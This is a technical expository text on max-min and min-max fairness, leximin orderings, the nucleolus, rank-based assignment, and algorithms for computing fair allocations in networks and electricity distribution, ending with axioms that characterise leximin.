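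Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues (2023), in *Leximin Approximation*, use a stricter definition. It excludes (9, 9, 90), because (9, 50, 50) is as good for the worst-off position and more than 10% better for the next. But it still allows some dominated allocations. For example, if x₁ can be at most 100 and x₁ + x₂ at most 200, then (95, 95) is a 0.9-approximation although (100, 100) is feasible. The paper also shows that a procedure which comes within 10% of the best value in each round can end at (94.5, 94.5). This allocation fails the stricter definition because (94.5, 105.5) is feasible and 94.5 is slightly less than 90% of 105.5.

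An additional step can remove the waste by choosing, among the feasible allocations that give nobody less than the approximate solution does, one with the largest total. The result is Pareto-optimal, since any allocation that dominated it would also give nobody less than the approximate solution and would have a larger total. It is still a 0.9-approximation by the first definition, because it ranks at least as high as the allocation it replaces. For the pair (94.5, 94.5), this step could produce (100, 100) or (94.5, 105.5). Both are Pareto-optimal, but only (100, 100) is max-min fair.

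## How does the definition change when smaller amounts are better?

When the entries are burdens, such as costs, workloads or delays, the worst-off person is the one with the largest entry. The fair rule therefore makes the largest burden as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on.

### Min-max fairness

Radunović and Le Boudec define min-max fairness as the counterpart of max-min fairness. An allocation x in X is min-max fair if, for every y in X and every person s with yₛ < xₛ, there is a person t with

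yₜ > xₜ and xₜ ≥ xₛ.

In words, lightening one person's burden always means adding to the burden of someone who already carries at least as much.

Results about max-min fairness carry over to burdens by a change of sign. Let −x be the vector x with every sign reversed, and let −X contain −x for every x in X. Then x is min-max fair on X exactly when −x is max-min fair on −X. To prove this, compare the two definitions part by part:

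1. yₛ < xₛ exactly when −yₛ > −xₛ, so the same people gain in both problems.
2. yₜ > xₜ exactly when −yₜ < −xₜ, so the same people lose.
3. xₜ ≥ xₛ exactly when −xₜ ≤ −xₛ, so the loser was at least as badly off as the gainer in one problem exactly when this is true in the other.

X has at most one min-max fair allocation, because two of them would give two max-min fair allocations on −X, which is impossible. If X is non-empty, convex and compact, so is −X, and a min-max fair allocation exists. Any min-max fair allocation x is also Pareto-optimal. If another allocation in X reduced someone's amount and increased nobody's, its negative would dominate −x, which cannot happen because −x is max-min fair on −X.

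Sorting −x from smallest to largest puts the largest burden first, so to compare two allocations of burdens, we sort each from largest to smallest and find the first position where they differ. The allocation with the smaller entry there ranks higher.

If the vectors (3, 5, 3), (4, 2, 4) and (5, 3, 2) from the earlier comparison show hours of work instead of benefits, we sort each from largest to smallest, which gives (5, 3, 3), (4, 4, 2) and (5, 3, 2). The best is now (4, 2, 4), followed by (5, 3, 2) and then (3, 5, 3). When the numbers were benefits, the ranking was (3, 5, 3), (4, 2, 4), (5, 3, 2). The new ranking is not the old one in reverse, because the comparison now starts with the largest entry.

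Indivisible tasks cause the same problem as indivisible goods. If two people have to do three equal tasks, the allocations (2, 1) and (1, 2) tie for best, and neither is min-max fair. Researchers who study the division of chores give each chore a negative utility and then apply ordinary leximin. *Equitable Allocations of Indivisible Chores* (2020) tests this method on simulated data and data from Spliddit, a fair-division website. In more than 80% of cases, the result was Pareto-optimal and had all the approximate fairness properties that the paper considers.

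### Conflicting meanings of "leximax"

Researchers in optimisation often call the ranking of burdens "leximax", and Radunović and Le Boudec call its best allocation "leximax minimal". In social choice, the same word can mean the opposite. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, apply it to utilities, where their leximax principle favours the best-off position, then the second best-off, and so on.

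They connect leximax with an "inequity principle" for cases where two people disagree about two options and nobody else is affected. If one of the two is better off than the other under both options, the principle ranks the option that person prefers higher. For example, it ranks utilities of (1, 9) above (2, 8). d'Aspremont and Gevers's "minimal equity" axiom requires only that the rule is not leximax.

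*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) uses "leximax" in a third way, to mean priority to the smallest utility, as Henzinger and colleagues do.

| Who uses "leximax" | What the numbers are | Compared first | Preferred | Choice between (1, 9) and (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radunović and Le Boudec | burdens | largest entries | smaller | (5, 5) |
| d'Aspremont and Gevers | utilities | largest entries | larger | (1, 9) |
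| Henzinger and colleagues | utilities | smallest entries | larger | (5, 5) |

### Sharing a load between two servers

Radunović and Le Boudec apply min-max fairness to a network in which two servers send parts of the same data stream to one client. The servers' loads are x₁ and x₂. The links limit the first load to 7, the second to 3 and the total to 8, and the client needs at least 7:

0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 7, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 3, 7 ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 8.

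The min-max fair loads are (4, 3). The definition requires a check of each server whose load could fall:

- Server 1 cannot go below 4. The client would then need more than 3 from server 2, which is over that server's limit.
- If server 2 goes below 3, server 1 has to go above 4 to keep the total at 7. Server 1 already had the larger load, so the condition holds.

The loads (5, 2) also give the client exactly 7, but they are not min-max fair, because moving to (4, 3) lowers the larger load and raises only the smaller one. Server 2's limit makes equal loads of 3.5 impossible.

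The feasible set is convex and compact, so a min-max fair allocation exists, but the simple filling procedure in the next section does not find it.

The limits of 7, 3 and 8 are the same as for the two flows in earlier sections, whose max-min fair rates were (5, 3). That allocation is still max-min fair on the servers' feasible set. Applying leximin to the loads without changing the sign would therefore give (5, 3), and server 1 would send a unit the client doesn't need.

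Without the minimum of 7, the min-max fair loads would be (0, 0), and the client would get no data. A problem about burdens needs some constraint that fixes how much work people have to do.

### Turning burdens into benefits

We can often describe a burden as a benefit, for example by counting free hours instead of working hours. This doesn't change the conclusion if the same strictly decreasing function converts everyone's burden, because such a function reverses all three comparisons in the sign-reversal proof, just as a change of sign does. If two workers each have 10 hours in a day, we can compare either their working hours, such as (4, 3), or their free hours, (6, 7).

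The answer can change when the function differs between people. Suppose two computers share a link that carries 10 megabits per second. The first is downloading a 40-megabit file and the second a 10-megabit file. The max-min fair speeds are (5, 5), which give delays of 8 and 2 seconds. The min-max fair delays are 5 seconds each, which require speeds of (8, 2). A higher speed shortens the delay for both computers, but equal speeds give different delays because the files differ in size. The min-max fair delays correspond to weighted max-min fair speeds, with the file sizes as weights.

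Costs and incomes can also lead to different rankings. Suppose two people have incomes of 10 and 5 and face a choice between two ways of sharing costs:

| Costs | Largest cost | Remaining incomes | Smallest remaining income |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 4 | (6, 2) | 2 |
| (5, 1) | 5 | (5, 4) | 4 |

Suppose two people start with 10 and 5 and bear costs x₁ and x₂. The costs (4, 3) are better than (5, 1) if we compare the costs themselves, because the largest cost is smaller. But if we compare what people have left, (5, 1) is better, because the poorer person keeps 4 instead of 2. The rankings differ because costs are converted to what is left by a different function for each person, 10 − x₁ for the first and 5 − x₂ for the second.

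The total costs differ in this example, but the conflict also arises when the total is fixed. *Progressivity, Inequality Reduction and Merging-Proofness in Taxation* (Ju and Moreno-Ternero, 2006) describes two taxes that raise a given amount. The head tax charges everyone the same, except that nobody pays more than their income. The leveling tax makes after-tax incomes as equal as possible without subsidizing anyone. To raise 7 from incomes of 10 and 5, the head tax charges (3.5, 3.5) and leaves (6.5, 1.5), while the leveling tax charges (6, 1) and leaves (4, 4).

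The head tax is min-max fair in payments. Anyone who pays less than the common charge is already paying their whole income, so if one person's tax is cut, someone who already pays the most has to make up the difference. For similar reasons, the leveling tax is max-min fair in remaining incomes. Yet the head tax takes 35% of the larger income and 70% of the smaller one, while the leveling tax takes 60% of the larger and 20% of the smaller.

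Creditors of a bankrupt company face a similar choice between equal payments and equal losses. Bandyopadhyay, Ertemel and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems*, give an example with claims of 10, 50 and 70 and only 100 to divide:

| Rule | Payments | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Payments as equal as possible | (10, 45, 45) | (0, 5, 25) |
| Losses as equal as possible | (0, 40, 60) | (10, 10, 10) |

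Under the first rule, the claimant with the smallest claim loses nothing and the one with the largest loses 25. Under the second, everyone loses 10, which leaves the claimant with the smallest claim with nothing. If the claims are for food that people need, what they receive probably matters more than how far it falls short of their claims. With commercial loans, equal losses are easier to defend. Someone has to decide which quantity measures how well off people are before using either definition to choose a division.

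### Complaints in a cooperative game

Game theorists apply the ranking of burdens to the complaints of groups. In a cooperative game, each group of players, called a coalition, has a worth v(S), which is what its members could obtain on their own. The players together obtain v(N) and have to divide it. If a division x gives the members of S a total of x(S), their complaint, or excess, is

e(S, x) = v(S) − x(S).

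A positive complaint means the coalition could do better by itself. David Schmeidler introduced the nucleolus in 1969. It is the division whose complaints, sorted from largest to smallest, form the lexicographically smallest list among all divisions that give each player at least what that player could get alone.

*Lecture 5. The nucleolus* has an example with three players. Each is worth 0 alone, players 1 and 2 are worth 5 together, each of the other two pairs is worth 6, and all three are worth 8. The table shows the complaints for the lecture's two divisions and for the nucleolus.

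| Coalition | (3, 3, 2) | (2, 3, 3) | (7/3, 7/3, 10/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 alone | −3 | −2 | −7/3 |
| 2 alone | −3 | −3 | −7/3 |
| 3 alone | −2 | −3 | −10/3 |

The largest complaint is 1 in both of the first two divisions. The second largest is 1 in (3, 3, 2) and 0 in (2, 3, 3), so (2, 3, 3) ranks higher. All three players together always have a complaint of 0, which doesn't affect the comparison.

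The complaints of the three pairs always add up to 17 − 2 × 8 = 1, because the pairs are worth 17 in total and each player belongs to two of them. The largest complaint is therefore at least 1/3, and it equals 1/3 only if all three pairs have the same complaint. The only division that achieves this is the nucleolus, (7/3, 7/3, 10/3). Player 3 gets more because both pairs that include player 3 are worth 6.

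The theorem about convex sets explains why the nucleolus exists and is unique. The set of permitted divisions is convex and compact, and every complaint is a linear function of the division, so the set of complaint vectors is also convex and compact. If at least one division is permitted, exactly one complaint vector is min-max fair. The complaints of single players in that vector determine what each player receives.

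Some researchers reverse the sign of the excess, so that larger amounts are better. *Flow Games with Public Arcs* (2026) sorts the excesses from smallest to largest and selects the lexicographically largest list, which is leximin applied to coalitions' surpluses instead of their complaints.

The nucleolus need not give players equal amounts, because the entries it compares belong to coalitions. *The nucleolus of large majority games* (2013) gives an example where four voters have 6, 4, 3 and 2 votes and need 8 to win. A winning coalition is worth 1 and a losing one 0. The nucleolus is (2/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5). The first voter can win with any one partner, while the other three can win without the first voter only if all three join together. The voter with 4 votes can therefore achieve no more than the voter with 2, and receives the same share.

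*A Cooperative Game-Theoretic Framework for Real-Time Deviation Settlement in Local Energy Communities* (2026) applies the nucleolus to communities whose members have to settle the costs of deviations in real time. It reports that, in the games it studies, the nucleolus leaves no coalition with a positive complaint, so no group of members could do better on its own. However, a complaint of 1 from a single household has the same weight as a complaint of 1 from a group of ten, although the single household's loss is ten times larger than the loss per household in the group.

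### Fairness in ranks

Ranks are another quantity for which smaller is better. Suppose a college assigns one room to each student, and every student lists the rooms in order of preference. A student who gets their first choice has rank 1, one who gets their second choice has rank 2, and so on. Leximin on ranks compares the worst ranks first.

Ekici, Ertemel and Yenmez (2026), in *Rawlsian equity*, propose a different notion for such problems. If two students want the same room, the one who ranks it lower has the stronger claim, so giving one student their fourth choice should take precedence over giving another their second. An assignment is Rawlsian equitable if no student prefers another's room to their own while having the stronger claim to it. A fixed order of students settles equal claims.

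In one example, students 1 and 2 prefer room a to b and b to c, while student 3 prefers b to a and a to c. When students have equal claims to a room, the one with the lower number gets it.

| Assignment | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | b | c | a | (2, 3, 2) |
| Q | a | c | b | (1, 3, 1) |

P is Rawlsian equitable, and no Rawlsian equitable assignment is better for any student. But leximin ranks Q higher, because the second-worst rank is 1 in Q and 2 in P. The worst rank is 3 in both, since everyone puts room c last. P is not Pareto-optimal, because students 1 and 3 would both gain by swapping rooms, without making student 2 worse off.

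Q is not Rawlsian equitable because student 2 would rather have room b than c, and ranks b second while student 3 ranks it first. Ekici and colleagues prove that, with these preferences, no assignment is both Rawlsian equitable and Pareto-optimal. The result is hard to defend as concern for the worst-off, because student 2's claim to b rules out the swap even though student 2 has room c either way. Ekici and colleagues also propose a weaker condition that is compatible with Pareto-optimality and selects Q.

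Their original notion does have practical advantages. A student can check it by comparing their own room with one other student's at a time, whereas leximin requires comparing whole assignments. A Rawlsian equitable assignment also always exists, but min-max fair ranks may not. In the example, giving a to student 2 and c to student 1 produces ranks (3, 1, 1), which tie with Q under leximin. Moving from Q to this assignment helps student 2, who had rank 3, and harms only student 1, who had rank 1, so Q is not min-max fair. The reverse move shows that the other assignment is not min-max fair either.

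The two notions also differ in what counts as worse off. Suppose a student gets their fifth choice and wants a room that they rank first and its holder ranks second. Leximin takes account of the student's poor overall result. The student has no claim under Rawlsian equity, which compares only how the two students rank the disputed room.

Both notions treat one student's second choice as equal to another's, although one student may be delighted with theirs and the other miserable. Ekici and colleagues call this a substantive assumption and accept it because preference lists provide no other basis for comparing students.

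Students may also gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose all three prefer a to b and b to c. The only Rawlsian equitable assignment then gives room a to student 1, b to student 2 and c to student 3. If student 2 pretends to prefer b to a, student 2's claim to a becomes the strongest, and the only Rawlsian equitable assignment gives a to student 2. Ekici and colleagues prove that no rule that always selects a Rawlsian equitable assignment can prevent such gains, and they report the same weakness in earlier criteria that give priority to the worst ranks.

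## How is a max-min fair allocation computed?

The repeated difference principle is close to a procedure for computing the allocation. The hard part is identifying whose allocation cannot rise any further. In simple networks, this is clear from which links are full. Other cases require solving a series of optimisation problems, some so hard that only approximate answers are practical.

### Water-filling

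The simplest method is water-filling. All entries start at zero and rise at the same speed. When an entry reaches a limit, we freeze it, and the others keep rising until they reach their own limits.

Take the two flows with x₁ ≤ 7, x₂ ≤ 3 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 8:

1. Both flows rise from 0 to 3. Flow 2 is then at its own limit, so we freeze it.
2. Flow 1 rises alone. At 5 the total reaches 8, so we freeze flow 1 as well.

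The result is (5, 3), the max-min fair allocation.

Bertsekas and Gallager describe the method for networks in which every session has a fixed route. In each round, we divide the spare capacity of each link by the number of sessions on it whose rates are still rising. We then raise all the rising rates by the smallest result, which fills at least one link, and the rates of the sessions on a full link stop rising. In one example, every link carries 1 unit. Sessions 2, 3 and 5 share a link, sessions 1 and 5 share another, and session 4 shares no links. All five rates rise to 1/3, which fills the link that sessions 2, 3 and 5 share. The rates of sessions 1 and 4 continue to 2/3, which fills the link that sessions 1 and 5 share. Session 4's rate then rises alone to 1.

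Some networks guarantee certain flows a minimum rate. Water-filling then starts each flow at its minimum and raises only the lowest rates. If flow 1 is guaranteed a rate of 6, flow 2 rises from 0 and stops at 2, so the allocation is (6, 2).

### Bottleneck links

A link is a bottleneck for a session if the link is full and no other session on it has a higher rate. Bertsekas and Gallager prove that feasible rates are max-min fair exactly when every session has a bottleneck link.

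Suppose session s has a bottleneck link. The link is full and no session on it has a higher rate than s, so s can gain only if a session with no more than s loses. This is the condition that the definition of max-min fairness sets for s. Now suppose s has no bottleneck link. Every full link on its route then carries a session with a higher rate than s. We can take a little from one such session on each of these links and give s the same amount. Only sessions with more than s lose, so the rates are not max-min fair.

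Water-filling gives every session a bottleneck. This is because a session stops when a link it uses is full, and the other sessions on that link stopped at the same rate or a lower one.

The theorem lets us check whether an allocation is max-min fair without comparing it with every alternative. In the two-flow example, flow 1 has a link of capacity 7, flow 2 has a link of capacity 3, and both use a link of capacity 8. At (5, 3), flow 2's own link is its bottleneck. Flow 1's bottleneck is the shared link, where its rate is the highest. At (7, 1), flow 2's own link has unused capacity, and flow 1 has a higher rate on the shared link. Flow 2 therefore has no bottleneck, and (7, 1) is not max-min fair.

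The links and sessions can also find the rates without a central computer. In a method by Hayden that Bertsekas and Gallager describe, each link keeps an estimate of the highest rate it can allow. In every round, the link divides its spare capacity by the number of its sessions and adds the result to this estimate. Each session then adopts the lowest estimate on its route. If the two flows and all the estimates start at zero, flow 2 gets 3 in the first round and stays there, while flow 1 gets 4, then 4.5, then 4.75, and approaches 5. In larger networks, the rates can fluctuate considerably before they settle, and links can be temporarily overloaded.

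Another approach avoids calculating rates. Each link serves its sessions in turn, one packet at a time, so a session that always has a packet waiting gets as much service as any other session on the link. The resulting rates are max-min fair if every session always has a packet waiting at its bottleneck link.

### Free disposal

Water-filling passes through lower allocations before it reaches the max-min fair one, and these must be feasible. Radunović and Le Boudec give a condition, free disposal, that guarantees this. Under free disposal, each person has a fixed minimum, and lowering anyone's entry to any level at or above that minimum keeps the allocation feasible. Capacity limits meet this condition because a link can always carry less.

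To see why the condition is enough, let T be the highest level that everyone can reach or exceed at once. Free disposal lets us lower anyone above T to T, or to their guaranteed minimum if that is higher. The resulting allocation is feasible, so the water can rise to T. The same argument applies to the people who remain in each later round.

The condition can fail when a total has a floor, as with the two servers that must together send a client at least 7 units. Water-filling for burdens looks for the lowest equal loads, but server 2's limit rules out equal loads, so the first step has no solution. Water-filling can still work on a set that has a floor and lacks free disposal. If each server can send at most 3 units and the total must be between 3 and 4, it finds (1.5, 1.5) in one step.

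Water-filling also needs limits on the amounts we want to compare. In the earlier network, where one of two senders has an additional direct link, raising the rates on all three routes together makes them fair across routes but not across senders. To make the senders' rates fair, we first have to eliminate the route rates from the constraints, which leaves x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2. Water-filling then gives the senders (1, 1).

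### The saturation algorithm

A more general method, the saturation algorithm, does not require equal amounts to be feasible. It divides the entries into fixed ones and free ones, which may still rise. All entries start free.

1. Find the largest τ for which every free entry can be at least τ while every fixed entry keeps at least its fixed value.
2. Take each free entry that equals τ in the solution. Find how high it can go if the other free entries stay at or above τ and the fixed entries keep their values. If it can't exceed τ, fix it there.
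3. Repeat until every entry is fixed.

For the two flows, the first round gives τ = 3. The solver may return (3, 3), in which both entries equal τ, so we can't tell from the solution alone which flow to fix. The tests in step 2 show that flow 1 can reach 5 while flow 2 stays at 3, but flow 2 can't exceed 3. We therefore fix flow 2, and the second round raises flow 1 to 5.

The algorithm also solves the server problem if the signs are reversed. In the first round, the smallest possible value of the larger load is 4, which leaves (4, 3) as the only possibility. Radunović and Le Boudec call their version max-min programming and prove that it finds the max-min fair allocation on any compact set that has one.

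On a convex set, every round fixes at least one entry. Suppose each free entry could rise above τ while the other free entries stayed at or above τ. Averaging one such allocation for each free entry gives another feasible allocation, because the set is convex. Every free entry in the average is larger than τ, because it exceeds τ in one of the allocations and is at least τ in the rest. This contradicts step 1, where τ was the largest possible value. For example, if (3, 1) and (1, 3) are both feasible, so is (2, 2), so τ can't be 1.

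With n entries, there are therefore at most n rounds. If the limits are linear, every problem in steps 1 and 2 is a linear program, which means maximising a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Most of the computation goes into the tests. Ogryczak and colleagues calculate that the algorithm may have to solve about n²/2 problems if all the final entries differ, or 5,000 for 100 entries. Returning to step 1 as soon as a test finds an entry to fix cuts this to about n²/4. But when all the final entries are equal, this shortcut is slower, requiring 2n + 1 problems instead of n + 1.

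We can often skip the tests because the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, also produces a multiplier for each constraint. The multiplier of a free entry measures how fast τ would rise if we let that entry fall below τ. In the first round, the multiplier is 0 for flow 1 and 1 for flow 2. Letting flow 2 fall one unit below τ would allow τ to rise from 3 to 4, while letting flow 1 fall below τ would not raise it.

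The multipliers of the free entries always add up to 1, so at least one is positive, and an entry with a positive multiplier can't exceed τ in any solution. We can fix all such entries at once. An entry with a multiplier of 0 may also be unable to rise. If so, the next round ends at the same τ, and at least one more entry then has a positive multiplier and can be fixed. This version needs at most n linear programs. Radunović and Le Boudec give the same figure for max-min programming, but their figure doesn't count any separate tests, so it applies only if the solver identifies the fixed entries along the way.

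Ogryczak and colleagues tried the multiplier version on a network of 16 nodes, with a data flow between each of the 120 pairs of nodes. The first round fixed 63 flows at a rate of 5.286, and the last of the 12 rounds fixed a single flow at 82.145. The computation took 0.2 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time. Where water-filling works, it takes even less computation, because each round only has to find the limit that the rising entries reach first.

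### What goes wrong on non-convex sets

Without convexity, the saturation algorithm may have no entry to fix. Ogryczak and colleagues give an example with only two feasible allocations, (1, 3) and (2, 1). The largest possible minimum is 1. Person 1 can rise to 2 and person 2 can rise to 3, so the algorithm fixes neither. Every round is therefore the same, and the algorithm never ends.

Max-min programming stops, but it can give a wrong answer. For example, the L-shaped region with outer corners (1, 3) and (3, 1) has no max-min fair allocation. The largest minimum is 1, so the procedure keeps an entry free only if it exceeds 1 in every allocation where nobody has less than 1 and somebody has more. Person 1 has exactly 1 at (1, 3), and person 2 has exactly 1 at (3, 1), so the procedure fixes both entries and returns (1, 1).

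This isn't even Pareto-optimal, since either corner gives one person two more units without taking any from the other. Radunović and Le Boudec therefore advise checking that a max-min fair allocation exists before using the procedure. One existence proof can cover a class of problems, such as all networks with linear capacity limits.

### Maximising the sums of the smallest entries

Ogryczak and colleagues also present a method that finds a leximin-optimal allocation whether or not the set is convex. It maximises S₁, the smallest entry, then S₂, the sum of the two smallest, without lowering S₁, then S₃, and so on. There is no need to determine which person's entry to fix. This produces the leximin order, as the earlier comparison of running totals showed.

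For the two flows, the largest possible S₁ is 3. The largest S₂ compatible with it is 8, which gives (5, 3). With (1, 3) and (2, 1), S₁ is 1 for both, but S₂ is 4 for the first and 3 for the second, so the method selects (1, 3). On the L-shaped region, it returns one of the two corners.

The difficulty is to express Sₜ in a form that a solver can handle. We could require every group of t people to have at least a certain total, but 100 people form about 10²⁹ different groups of 50. Ogryczak and colleagues use a much shorter formula:

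Sₜ(x) = the maximum over r of [t × r − Σⱼ max(r − xⱼ, 0)].

Here r is a trial level, and the sum adds up how far people fall short of it. Raising r by one unit adds t to the first term and subtracts 1 for every person below r, so it increases the expression as long as fewer than t people are below r. At the best level, the t people with the smallest entries are at or below r and nobody else is below it. Subtracting their shortfalls from t × r leaves the sum of their entries.

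For x = (4, 9, 6) and t = 2, for example:

| Trial level r | 2 × r | Total shortfall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 6 | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| 9 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 11 | 9 |

The maximum is 10, which is the sum of the two smallest entries, 4 and 6.

To put this into a linear program, we introduce an auxiliary variable dⱼ for each person's shortfall:

maximise t × r − (d₁ + … + dₙ), subject to dⱼ ≥ r − xⱼ and dⱼ ≥ 0 for every j.

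The solver makes each dⱼ as small as it can, so dⱼ equals the shortfall. For 100 people, each sum needs only 101 extra variables and 200 inequalities.

The method takes n steps, one for each sum, while the saturation algorithm often fixes many entries at once. On the 16-node network, the method would need 120 steps instead of 12, and Ogryczak and colleagues expect it to be slower on convex problems in general. If only a few different values can occur, a shorter version minimises the total shortfall below each value in turn, starting with the second lowest. With twelve possible benefit levels, this takes eleven steps, however many people there are.

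On non-convex sets, each step can be very hard. For example, if each data flow must follow a single route chosen by the planner, the routing problem becomes NP-complete, so it probably has no efficient exact method.

### Approximate solvers

A small solver error can prevent the saturation algorithm from finishing. In a 2023 example by Hartman and colleagues, two people share one unit, so the correct answer is (0.5, 0.5). Suppose the solver returns 0.49 as the largest minimum. Each person can then reach 0.51 while the other keeps 0.49, so the algorithm fixes neither share and may never stop. Hartman and colleagues instead maximise the sums in turn, because that method always ends after n steps.

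They first had to decide what counts as approximately leximin-optimal. Suppose the leximin-optimal allocation is (1, 2, 3) and (0.9, 1000, 1000) is also feasible. If we accept any allocation that reaches 90% of the optimum at each position, we accept (0.9, 1.8, 2.7), although (0.9, 1000, 1000) is just as good for the worst-off and hundreds of times better for the others. If we instead require 90% of the best second entry possible when the first is allowed to fall to 0.9, the second entry must be at least 900, and the leximin-optimal allocation itself fails.

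Their definition avoids both problems. For a factor α between 0 and 1, it rejects x if some feasible y has a sorted entry more than 1/α times the corresponding entry of x and is at least as large as x at every lower position. This rejects (0.9, 1.8, 2.7) but accepts (1, 2, 3), since (0.9, 1000, 1000) is smaller than (1, 2, 3) at the lowest position.

If the solver comes within a factor α of the best value in every step, the final allocation meets this definition with a factor of

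α² / (1 − α + α²).

This is about 0.99 for α = 0.99, about 0.89 for α = 0.9, and 1/3 for α = 0.5. It does not depend on the number of people, so errors do not build up over the n steps.

### From weighted sums to fair lotteries

Maximising a sum of utilities is often much easier than maximising the smallest one. When dividing indivisible goods among people whose utilities add up across items, we can maximise the sum by giving each item to the person who values it most, but finding the division with the largest minimum utility is NP-hard. Hartman and colleagues (2025) show that a solver for maximising the sum is enough to find a leximin-optimal lottery.

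The solver has to accept any non-negative weights c₁, …, cₙ and return an outcome that maximises c₁u₁ + … + cₙuₙ, where uᵢ is person i's utility. When two people want the same item, each call to the solver gives it to only one of them. Different weights give it to different people, and a lottery can combine these outcomes.

The algorithm chooses the weights and the lottery as follows:

1. It maximises the sums of the smallest expected utilities in turn. For each sum, it tries out target values and looks for the smallest total probability with which outcomes could reach the target. If this is at most 1, the target is attainable, and any leftover probability goes to an outcome that gives everyone zero.
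2. This search is a linear program with one variable per outcome, so it may have an enormous number of variables. Every linear program has a dual, a related program in which variables and constraints change places. The dual has few variables but one constraint per outcome.
3. Some of the dual's variables determine a weight for each person, and the constraint for an outcome requires its weighted sum of utilities to be at most 1. The solver finds the outcome with the largest weighted sum. If that outcome meets its constraint, so do all the others.
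4. The ellipsoid method can solve the dual with nothing more than such checks. From its solution, the algorithm obtains a lottery over a manageable number of outcomes.

If the solver always comes within a factor α of the largest weighted sum, the lottery is an α-approximation for the same α. This guarantee uses the weaker definition of approximation from the discussion of Pareto-optimality, under which (0.9, 1.8, 2.7) is acceptable.

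For goods with additive utilities, the method finds an exactly leximin-optimal lottery in polynomial time. If additional items are worth less to people who already have many, it achieves an approximation factor of 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, with high probability, and achieving a better factor is NP-hard. When a lottery decides who can attend an event and groups of friends want to go only if all of them get in, the method can come arbitrarily close to the optimum. It requires non-negative utilities, and Hartman and colleagues leave open whether something similar is possible for burdens.

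### Dividing electricity

Where demand for electricity exceeds supply, the shares in such a lottery can be fractions of the day. Every household then actually receives its share, which removes the main drawback of a single draw.

Baghel, Ravsky and Segal-Halevi (2026), in *Time and Supply Fairness in Electricity Distribution using k-times bin packing*, assume that a household benefits only if its full demand is met. Suppose three households demand 2, 1 and 1 kilowatts and the supply is 3. Splitting them into two groups that take turns gives each household power half the time. But any two households can be connected at once, so rotating through the three pairs gives each household power two thirds of the time.

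In general, they put every household into k different groups and try to use as few groups as possible. With q groups, each household has power for k/q of the time. They prove that the longest possible equal time can always be achieved with some k below a limit that depends only on the number of households. A fast method goes through the households k times, putting each one into the first group that has room and doesn't already contain it. For k = 2 and large problems, this needs at most about 1.6 times the minimum number of groups, compared with 1.7 for k = 1. On data from 367 Nigerian households, their methods gave the worst-off households more connection time than earlier methods did.

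Giving households equal connection times can waste electricity. *Fairly Wired* (Hartman, Baghel and Segal-Halevi, 2025) considers three households that each demand 2 kilowatts and share a supply of 4 kilowatts. Household 2 can have power only when household 1 does, because its line runs through household 1. Connecting households 1 and 2 for half the day and household 3 for the other half gives each household power for 1/2 of the day. But household 1 can stay connected while household 3 is connected, which gives (1, 1/2, 1/2). Maximin ranks the two schedules equally because the smallest share is 1/2 in both, while leximin selects the second.

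Even finding the largest minimum is NP-hard in this setting, with or without restrictions on the lines. Suppose the supply is exactly half the total demand. If every household has power half the time, together they use the entire supply, so the total demand of the connected households must equal the supply at every moment. This is possible only if the households can be split into two groups with equal demand, and deciding whether such a split exists is a well-known NP-hard problem.

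*Fairly Wired* therefore uses the reduction to weighted sums. The solver must choose the group of households with the largest total weight whose demands fit within the supply, which is the knapsack problem. If the lines form a tree, the group must also include every household between a chosen one and the power station. The solver rounds the weights so that few different totals are possible, then finds the group with the smallest demand for each total. For any ε > 0, this gives a (1 − ε)-approximation of the leximin-optimal schedule in time polynomial in the size of the problem and 1/ε. Whether the same is possible for networks with loops is an open question.

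Baghel and colleagues also compare households by the energy they receive instead of their connection time. With demands of 1, 2 and 3 kilowatts and a supply of 5, one schedule gives each household an average of 1 kilowatt. The first household can't use more than that, but the other two can. If the first is always connected and the others take turns, for 3/5 and 2/5 of the time, the averages are 1, 1.2 and 1.2 kilowatts. For larger problems, they try permanently connecting different numbers of the households with the smallest demands, divide the remaining supply among the rest, and keep the schedule that leximin ranks highest. They offer these methods as heuristics and don't guarantee how close the results come to the optimum.

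## Which principles lead to this ranking and no other?

Leximin is one of many complete and transitive rankings of allocations. Others rank allocations by their total, or by their middle entry with some rule for ties. In the 1970s, several economists looked for sets of general conditions that only leximin meets. Anyone who accepts all the conditions in such a set has to accept leximin.

### The conditions

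d'Aspremont and Gevers imagine a planner who knows how well off each person would be in each of at least three states of society. Person i's utility in state x is u(x, i). The planner wants a rule that turns any possible table of utilities into a complete and transitive ranking of the states. Two conditions on this rule are:

- Independence: the ranking of x and y depends only on people's utilities in x and y. If two tables agree on u(x, i) and u(y, i) for every i, they lead to the same ranking of x and y.
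- Strong Pareto: if u(x, i) ≥ u(y, i) for every i, then x ranks at least as high as y. If the inequality is also strict for someone, x ranks higher.

Together these imply that the ranking of states depends only on their lists of utilities. We can therefore go back to comparing vectors, and write a ≽ b for "a ranks at least as high as b" and a ≻ b for "a ranks higher than b".

This is already a substantial commitment. *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings* (d'Aspremont, 1985) repeats Sen's example of a rich person and a poor person whose utilities are (10, 4) in one state and (8, 7) in another. The change from the first to the second might come from a tax that helps the poor person, or from the rich person falling off a motorcycle into a ditch while the poor person watches with delight. A rule that meets both conditions must treat the two cases alike, and leximin favours (8, 7) in both. The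 objection applies equally to utilitarianism, and it is much weaker when the numbers measure income or bandwidth instead of satisfaction.

The other conditions are easiest to state for vectors:

- Anonymity: a ties with every rearrangement of its entries.
- Separability: people who have the same amount in a and b don't affect how a and b rank. If aᵢ = bᵢ for everyone in some group, we can replace these shared amounts with any others, as long as they are still the same in both vectors, and the ranking stays as it was.
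- Comparability of levels only: for every strictly increasing function φ, a ≽ b exactly when (φ(a₁), …, φ(aₙ)) ≽ (φ(b₁), …, φ(bₙ)).

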